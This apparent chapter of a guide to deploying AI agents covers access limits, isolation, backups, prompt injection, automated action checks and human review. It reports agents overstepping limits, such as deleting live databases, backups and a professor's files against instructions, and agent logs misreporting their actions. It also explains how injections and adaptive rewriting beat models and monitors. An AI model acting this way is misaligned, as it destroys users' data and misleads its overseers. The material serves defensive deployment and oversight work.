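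| Impossible to undo | Deleting the only copy of a file | Deleting a database along with its backups | Emailing a patient's record to the wrong person |

A backup restores an organisation's own data, but it can't remove an email from someone else's inbox. Even if the sender can recall the message, the recipient may already have read or copied it. A company can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but it can't do that with a patient's diagnosis.

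Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, found this limit when they compared controls on coding agents, which write software and work mainly through typed commands. One system, YoloFS, showed the agent what each command had changed so that it could undo mistakes. With YoloFS, 21.2 percent of 682 tasks with a built-in hazard still ended in harm, about the same as the 19.7 percent without any approval step. The researchers attribute this to leaked credentials, which can't be taken back.

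An action can also become harder to undo the longer it goes unnoticed. A company can cancel a duplicate payment before the bank processes it, but afterward it has to ask the supplier for the money back.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent's access token had such broad permissions that an error in a test environment damaged the live system. The cloud provider also let a single request erase the data and the backups without confirmation. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

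*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes an agent that had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them. Fortune (2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes. In both cases the rule was only an instruction, which a model can fail to follow. If the agents' accounts had lacked permission to delete live data, the system would have refused the requests.

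An agent needs its own account with the least access its job requires. An expense agent's account might be able to read receipts and save drafts, but not submit claims or open other employees' files. This stops the agent from acting outside its job, though it can still enter a wrong amount in a draft. Some old record systems offer no role narrower than "staff", so organisations using them have to rely more on the other measures.

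A read-only account is a good starting point because it prevents wrong edits and deletions. The agent can still misread a record, and if it can open any website, it could leak the data, so the organisation should also restrict outgoing connections.

Limits on spending and volume reduce the damage from errors that repeat quickly. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a September 2026 incident in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds after the user had told it to change only a test copy. Few people could have intervened in time, but a limit of 100 deletions per run would have stopped it within a second. The surrounding software has to enforce the limit, because a limit written in the prompt is another instruction that the agent may also fail to follow. Even an enforced limit does little against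 a single damaging action, or against small errors that stay below it for months.

### When isolation fails

An isolated environment doesn't protect the live accounts an agent logs in to, and it contains other damage only if it is set up correctly.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the internet connected. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Willison (2026) quotes the company's count of six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, with four of the six affecting the same organisation.

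Blocking outgoing connections, and confirming before the tests that the block worked, would probably have prevented this. Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). The models were taking part in hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, so the incidents are little evidence of how often an office agent would break into anything. But an office could easily make the same mistake by telling an agent that it is working on test data when its login connects to the live system.

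Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Stronger isolation would not have prevented it, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Drafts, backups and logs

If an agent saves messages as drafts instead of sending them, a person can check them for errors before they leave the organisation. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, prevented his agent from automatically sending emails or chat messages to other people. The reviewer can still miss errors, and drafts help only if the agent's account has no permission to send.

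Backups protect against deletion and overwriting if the agent can't delete them too. PocketOS's backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one deletion removed both. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that he recovered the files because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

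A backup also has to predate the mistake. If nobody notices for two months that a script has archived unpaid invoices, 30 days of backups will contain only the damaged list. A record of each change is more useful in this case, because it lets someone restore only the affected invoices.

Logs help people notice an error sooner and work out which records it affected, but they don't prevent errors by themselves. A useful log shows the values before and after each change, not just the agent's own account of what it did, and the agent doesn't have permission to edit it. A log that includes screenshots may contain passwords or patient data, so it needs its own access limits.

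### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or other material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. This works because the model receives the user's request and the page's content together and can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't.

Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to download one invoice from a customer portal. A malicious banner on the page contains an instruction to export the full session history. If the agent has broad permission to upload files and nobody has to approve the upload, private data can leave the company. Without that permission, the agent could follow the instruction without leaking any data.

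Browsing is riskier than working on closed data, which only staff can write to, because anyone can publish a web page. But many records that look closed contain text from outsiders, such as invoices from suppliers and emails from customers, so an agent that processes them can encounter a prompt injection without opening a browser.

The measured success of these attacks depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected injections that a working browser agent had encountered, mostly between September 2025 and September 2026. They tested seven models on 1,024 tasks in a sandbox. If an injection failed in its original form, an automated attacker rewrote it using the agent's response, making up to 64 attempts in all. For four of the models, the table shows the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded.

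| Model | Injection as found | After rewriting | After rewriting, attacks that had to change data or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The rates after rewriting count one success in 64 attempts as enough, like Pass@k for the attacker. They apply to a determined attacker who can watch the agent respond, not to a typical web page. The lower rates in the last column leave out attacks that only changed the agent's answer, but a false answer can also do harm if someone acts on it.

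Warning an agent about a suspicious page may not be enough. In a study of 15 models, 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection involved a page that the same model had recognised as an attack in a separate test. Filters that block suspicious pages also block some harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model that detected attacks most accurately, wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 percent of clean pages. A small model trained to detect attacks wrongly flagged 1 to 7 percent, depending on the page format.

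Results are much better on fixed attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. No attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with automatic action checks switched on, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its own checks. Without the checks, attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the Claude models' resistance came from the models themselves.

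The attackers had developed these injections against an older Claude model and did not adapt them to the models tested. The ten attempts at each scenario may also tend to succeed or fail together. If so, the evidence is closer to 72 independent trials than 720, and zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4 percent. The attack success rate against Sonnet 5 was 0 percent in this test and 30.7 percent in *BrowseSafe++*. These results are compatible because only *BrowseSafe++* let the attacker keep trying, and it ran the model without Anthropic's checks.

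### Checking each action before it runs

An automated action check is a program, usually a second language model, that approves or blocks each action before it takes effect. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, partly because in an experiment it had caught dangerous commands more often than people did. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

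Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that allows reading, searching and edits inside the project folder without a check. Other actions, such as commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that sorts them into safe and dangerous. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt, and then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the content of pages and files, so these can't directly persuade it to allow a dangerous action. A separate filter scans incoming content for prompt injections and warns the agent if it finds any.

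The default rules block actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, use credentials the agent happened to find, or affect other people's work. In one case at Anthropic, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control, but the classifier blocked the action.

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user, who approves actions by hand. If the agent is running with no user present, the program stops.

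### How often action checks fail

In Anthropic's early tests, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real use, and blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The quick stage alone would have missed only 6.6 percent but blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions, so Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions.

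Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. Anthropic warns that 7 percent is not the miss rate in ordinary use, and that auto mode "does not eliminate risk". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

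Independent tests have found much higher miss rates on vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) used 128 software-operations tasks that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear. A task might ask the agent to delete old files without saying whose files it may delete. A November study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested newer versions of three products on the same tasks.

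| Test | Product | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | Claude Code | 81% | 32% of those checked |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Code | 54% (13 of 24) | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues | OpenAI's Codex | 93% (78 of 84) | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Alibaba's Qwen Code | 80% (28 of 35) | 31% |

The 81 percent includes actions that never reached the classifier. In that test, 37 percent of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows automatically. The classifier still missed 70 percent of the unauthorised actions it examined.

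Vague requests explain most of these failures. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When they added a sentence stating the permitted scope, such as only the user's own files in one environment, the checks missed 8 to 26 percent of the same actions and blocked fewer authorised ones. Using a stronger model as the checker brought no such improvement.

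Clear limits also changed what the agents attempted. In 384 new runs that stated the scope, no agent proposed an unauthorised action. These limits were complete and correct because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answer key, and an employee's instructions often won't be. Even so, adding a sentence about scope takes almost no effort.

A harmless-looking command may start a program that deletes files. Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that takes a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command without network access, and gives a second model a report of what changed. Caper then keeps the result or restores the snapshot. On 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, the rate of harmful outcomes was 7.8 percent with Caper and 62.7 percent with auto mode. Caper blocked only 1 percent of matching harmless tasks. The test ran auto mode with other companies' models, so the comparison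 does not measure the product that Anthropic sells.

All these checks were designed mainly for typed commands, and clicks are harder to judge. A command to delete a file usually names the file, but the checker needs the screenshot to tell a click on "Next" from a click on "Submit". That screenshot may contain an injection. Caper's approach also can't extend to a supplier's website, because the customer can't snapshot and restore the supplier's server.

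The other limits are necessary even with a good check. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs, or ten times in 10,000 runs. A check that misses 17 percent of these attempts would let about two through, and one that misses 54 percent would let about five through. If the agent's account can only save drafts, each missed attempt results in a bad draft. With the access the PocketOS agent had, one missed attempt could delete the company's database.

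## What human reviewers catch and miss

A drafts-only rule protects an organisation only if the reviewer notices the errors in the drafts. In the earlier expense example, the reviewer caught 90 percent of the errors and the expected loss was about $14 a claim. If the reviewer caught 50 percent, the expected loss would be $52 a claim, and at 14 percent it would be $87.

A human reviewer can miss an error or reject correct work. How often each happens matters, because a reviewer who rejects every draft catches all the errors but rejects all the correct work too.

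### One dangerous command among routine requests

Many agents ask a person for permission before acting. In August 2026, when Anthropic was making its automatic action check the default in Claude Code, it published an experiment on how well people handle these requests. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

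The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent, and the automatic check blocked 937, or 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same.

Adding the testers to the check would have helped very little. Of the 116 commands the check allowed, the testers blocked only 6, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 if their misses had been unrelated to the check's. The commands that got past the check were probably harder for people to spot too, so a second layer of review can add less than you would expect from its own catch rate.

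### How far the experiment carries over

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6 percent by only about two points either way. The artificial setting is a bigger problem. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a developer protecting a live project might look harder. But people are often more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, so the true rate among working developers could be higher or lower.

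Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it was already making. The task was coding, where an approval request shows a typed command. An accounts clerk would see a supplier's name and an amount, which may be easier to judge.

The test also favored the automatic check, because the commands were obviously dangerous. Such checks miss far more when the user's request is vague. A person may know what the request meant, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the check.

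Fatigue may not explain all of the decline during long sessions. Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work or skill.

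These results are good evidence that people miss most of the obvious dangers in a long series of routine requests, but they aren't a reliable guide to the share that office reviewers would catch.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of the agent's plans for whole jobs. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of users have at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands.

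The contrast suggests that people's attention is better spent on a few substantial decisions than on many small ones. A plan covers the whole job and is easy to change before the work starts. But neither percentage measures how often reviewers catch problems, because nobody knows how many of the actions or plans were bad. If 97 percent of the actions were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of all actions. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design. And even with a sound plan for an expense claim, the agent can still enter the wrong amount later.

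A long record of approvals is also poor evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, attributes some repeated approval to habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A company that removes a check because staff always approve the request might be mistaking these for trust.

Approval requests can also give reviewers too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

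Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Overall, 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61 percent. It was 70 percent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43 percent among those who didn't. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The answers are self-reported and the sample was not representative, so the survey is better evidence about developers' habits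 than about how many errors they let through.

### Automation bias

Even a fresh reviewer with only one result to check can miss an error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking other evidence. Researchers described this bias long before AI agents existed, and *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces the concern to Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, the person becomes its supervisor but loses the practice needed to step in when it fails. Later studies found that people monitor reliable automation less closely, and that trust and workload affect how much they defer to it.

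When an agent makes fewer errors, its reviewer can catch a smaller share of them. For example, if the agent's error rate falls from 20 to 10 percent, but the share of errors the reviewer catches falls from 90 to 80 percent, the rate of uncaught errors stays at 2 percent.

Research on AI systems that only give advice also shows that adding a person doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

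Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. When a failed check came with a comment pointing out the problem, they readily identified it.

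Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of that difference may be the time the repair took. Programming skill also helped. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects, compared with 57 percent for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so an organisation should give more weight to knowledge of the work than to experience with agents when choosing reviewers.

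In everyday work, people have even more reason to take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Afterwards, many checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed a summary. Some were much stricter with important software, and one read and approved every line.

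The developers also tended to trust the agent more on unfamiliar subjects, where they were least able to spot a mistake. One had released a feature written in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said. Similarly, an office clerk might approve an agent's tax treatment without understanding it.

Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked for the same company, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, so other workplaces may differ. The researchers see the shortcuts as a necessary adaptation to agents that produce more than people can fully check. The interviews can't show how many errors reviewers missed as a result.

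### What a better display can do

The agent's record of its own work, the obvious thing to give a reviewer, can be long and misleading. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using a computer-use agent, Magentic-UI. In the first study, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to an online food order, but the cart in the browser contained two.

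The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each with a link to the relevant screenshot. In the final study, new participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, using either the ordinary record or the new display.

| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when someone found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
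| Confidence when someone accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain in accuracy came from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one. The new display also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. One likely reason is that it put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's record showed it as met, even if the record was wrong. The study had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit, but it shows that a clearer display can make people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

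In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a diagram of the agent's steps helped reviewers judge its work. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed completed office-type jobs, each containing an error. In some sessions they saw only the request, a list of progress steps and the output. In others they could also open the diagram, which showed each step and where its data went. They judged the job correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65 percent) and 7 of 23 without it (30 percent). The benefit depended on the kind of error.

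| Error | Found without diagram | Found with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of news articles went to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| A list of non-fiction books was never saved to its own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Old customer reviews were added again as new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| A made-up place on a job applicant's CV counted as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The diagram showed missing or misdirected steps as gaps or wrong connections. It was little help with the false location, because the agent had performed the right steps on bad information. Similarly, a diagram of an expense claim could show that the agent never opened the policy, but not that it misread $2,353.99 as $2,553.99.

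How people used the evidence also mattered. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and those who looked only at the diagram were wrong both times. Those who compared sources, such as by checking the request against the output, were right in 17 of 23. More careful people may have been more likely to compare sources, so comparing them may not explain the whole difference. Every job contained an error, so the study did not test whether the diagram would lead people to reject good work.

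### Information in the approval request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on approving office actions. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no sign of the problem.

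Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, involving email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing. The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different kind of request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
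| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant history linked and the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the action's effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. In the auditor example, the best version would state that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the person would have to compare that with the instruction to send only totals. Even with that version, people in the study approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

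With the plain description, participants refused 45 percent of unsafe requests, far more than the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's experiment. This may be because half the requests they saw were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw only one unsafe request per session. The people and tasks also differed, but a catch rate measured when errors are common is probably higher than reviewers would achieve when errors are rare.

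### Designing the review

Good evidence takes time to read, and the best requests in Hossain and colleagues' study took about twice as long to judge as the plainest ones. An organisation that uses such requests therefore has to ask less often. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared a few well-placed checks during a job with a single check at the end. Of 48 participants, 81 percent preferred the intermediate checks. Jobs with these checks took 13.5 percent less time on average, including the time spent repairing the agent's mistakes, because people could correct a mistake before the agent built on it. The result supports checking occasionally at useful points rather than approving every click.

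Each approval request should show the evidence that would reveal a mistake. For an expense claim, that means the receipt beside the amount and the policy limit beside the category. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether an action can be undone, so the reviewer knows when to slow down. The developer survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* offers some indirect support for showing concrete evidence. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

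As in script testing, a program can check the final state, so nobody has to rely on the agent's account. In the food order, a program that counted the items in the cart would have exposed the false log entry. The reviewer's time is then best spent on what the program can't check, such as whether a dinner had a business purpose.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can measure its own catch rate by planting errors, on the same principle as Anthropic's experiment. Someone who doesn't do the reviewing adds realistic mistakes to some correct drafts and mixes these drafts with the ordinary work. The system records which ones the reviewers stop, and withdraws any they approve before the mistakes take effect. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that the reviewers send back.

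The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors nobody noticed. In an invented example, reviewers stop 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60 percent, and 30 real errors over the same period. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 50, and about 20 got through. The share of errors that people miss, 40 percent in this example, is the figure that was missing from the earlier rule for choosing tasks.

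Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate, however. The true catch rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent, which would mean that between about 7 and 53 real errors got through. If reviewers had caught 60 of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 50 to 70 percent.

The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed between 8 and 75 percent of the hidden defects, depending on the task. A test using obvious typing mistakes would therefore be a poor measure of how well reviewers catch missing receipts or claims charged to the wrong project. Planted errors should also be rare, because seeing many of them may make reviewers more alert than they are in normal work.

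Telling reviewers how they did may improve their work. Participants in that experiment saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second, though by then they had also had more practice and knew better what to expect. Any extra alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but planting a few errors every week may work better than holding one large test each year.

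## Deciding which cases a person must review

Careful review takes time, and people may miss more errors in a long series of requests, so an organisation has to decide where review is most useful. Krentsel and colleagues describe human judgement as a scarce resource that developers have to balance against computing power and the agent's ability. For a deployed agent, this means choosing which jobs a person reviews and at what point in each job.

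### When a person can step in

| Point of review | What a person can still prevent | What it is too late or too early to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the plan | A wrong approach, such as applying last year's travel policy | Mistakes in carrying out a good plan, such as a misread amount |
| Approval just before an irreversible action | That action, such as sending a payment | Harm from earlier actions, such as a leak while browsing |
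| Inspection of the finished result | Use of a wrong result, if the agent has only saved a draft | Anything that has already left the organisation |
| Later sampling | Repeats of the error, and lasting damage if someone can still undo it | The immediate effects of the error |

Approval of a plan covers only the information the agent had at the time. If a colleague's email changes an expense claim an hour later, nobody has approved the revised task.

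Approval just before an action is late enough to cover such changes, provided the person can see the actual screen. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common fault was a mismatch between an agent's reported and actual actions. One agent's log read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed July 9th selected. Someone approving that booking needs to see the selected date, because the log would look correct.

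The same researchers built a mathematical model for deciding when to interrupt a long job. For each possible gap between checks, it adds up the time a person would expect to spend confirming the work so far, searching forward from the last confirmed step if something is wrong, and waiting while the agent redoes the rest. It then works backwards from the end of the job to find the set of checks with the lowest expected total. Frequent checks are worthwhile when the agent often makes mistakes or is slow to redo its work, but they mostly waste time when mistakes are rare. This fits the preliminary study, in which seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, but one would rather have done the job by hand than check every step.

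The model assumes that the agent can redo any wrong step, so it doesn't account for mistakes in live software that can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong supplier. It also assumes that everything before a confirmed step is correct, although participants in the preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. An organisation could use such a model to space out checks within reversible work, but it still needs a check before each irreversible action where a mistake would do significant harm, however long the check takes.

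### Choosing cases by action, by confidence or at random

The simplest rule is to have a person review certain types of action, such as every refund above $500 or every email to an outside address. Staff can write the rule in advance, and ordinary software can enforce it regardless of what the agent reports. It also focuses review on the errors that would do the most harm. However, it misses every mistake in a type of action that nobody listed. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a company may not realise that large refunds need approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure one.

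A second option is to have the agent give a confidence figure with each result and to send every result below a chosen threshold to a person. This can find errors in routine cases, but only if the agent is usually less confident when it is wrong. An agent that accepted an incomplete list of bank charges may be just as confident as one that had the full list. An attacker who can plant instructions in an invoice might also get the agent to report high confidence, so this rule should not be the only protection for payments.

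Random selection gives every case the same chance of review. It finds errors inefficiently, because a reviewer who looks at 30 percent of cases will see only about 30 percent of the errors. But it is the only one of the three rules that gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agent is wrong. Reviewing only low-confidence cases, for example, misses the mistakes the agent makes with high confidence.

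The rules work well together. A company could review all large payments, then the remaining cases where the agent is least confident, then a small random sample of the cases that would otherwise go unreviewed. Suppose a reviewer thoroughly checks a sample of 50 and finds that four are wrong. The company's best estimate is that 8 percent of the otherwise unreviewed cases are wrong, though with so small a sample the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 19 percent.

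### The reliability of agent and reviewer together

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and gets 200 of them wrong. A person reviews 300 runs, which contain 140 of the errors. The reviewer catches 90 percent of those, or 126, and misses 14. The other 60 errors are in runs that nobody reviewed. That leaves 74 errors, so 92.6 percent of the final results are correct.

If the reviewer catches only 13.6 percent of the errors they see, the rate in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the same 300 reviews stop about 19 errors. About 181 remain, so 81.9 percent of the results are correct, compared with 80 percent without any review.

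In general, let s be the share of errors that fall within the reviewed cases and k the reviewer's catch rate. The reviewer removes a fraction s × k of the errors. If p is again the chance that a run contains an error, then:

Chance that a final result is wrong = p × (1 − s × k)

If the reviewer sees each error in time to undo it, the term in brackets is the share of errors that nobody catches, called m in the earlier rule for choosing tasks. Because s and k are multiplied, a low value of either one limits the share of errors caught. The table applies the formula to the same 1,000 runs.

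| Runs reviewed | Errors among them | Errors left, 90% catch rate | Errors left, 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 300 at random | About 60 | 146 | 192 |
| 300 that contain most of the errors | 140 | 74 | 181 |
| All 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 173 |

With the good reviewer, choosing the right 300 runs leaves half as many errors as choosing 300 at random. The poor reviewer removes only 27 errors even when reviewing every run. An organisation whose reviewers catch few errors would therefore gain more from improving its reviews than from doing more of them.

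The calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch and introduce no new ones. Real reviewers sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. Of the 300 reviewed runs, 160 were correct to begin with, so a reviewer who spoils 5 percent of these adds eight errors. The good reviewer would still be well worth having, since the total would rise only from 74 to 82. But the poor reviewer fixes just 19 errors, so spoiling more than about 12 percent of the correct runs would leave the company with more errors than it would have with no review.

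An error count also leaves out how much each error costs. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 runs each involve a $5,000 payment, the other 900 each involve a $50 payment, and the agent gets a fifth of each group wrong. The errors would cost $109,000 if nobody caught any. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors in the runs they check, reviewing the 100 large payments leaves $19,000 of losses. Reviewing the 300 runs picked by confidence leaves about $40,000, assuming they contain 70 percent of the errors of each size. The confidence rule catches many more errors, but it takes three times as many reviews and prevents less of the loss.

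### Testing a review policy before relying on it

We have to measure s, the share of errors that a rule sends to review, on cases where someone already knows the right answer. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the data company Scale AI, set out a procedure for this in *READY or Not*. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

The organisation first sets a target, such as getting 76 percent of final results correct. It runs the agent on a representative set of past cases and records each answer, whether it was right, and how confident the agent was. Using half of the cases, it looks for the cheapest review policy that meets the target. If each review costs the same, that is the policy with the fewest reviews. It then tests the policy, unchanged, on the other half.

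READY uses the unseen cases to calculate a lower bound, a cautious estimate that allows for luck in the sample. The policy passes only if this bound reaches the target. If it fails, the organisation needs new cases to test an adjusted threshold, because reusing the same ones would fit the policy to the test.

The researchers tested this precaution on policies for 16 agent systems at 31 different targets. Of the policies chosen because they only just met the target on the first half of the cases, 46 percent also met it on the second half. That rose to 95 percent when the researchers required an extra five percentage points on the first half.

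### Nearly equal accuracy, different amounts of review

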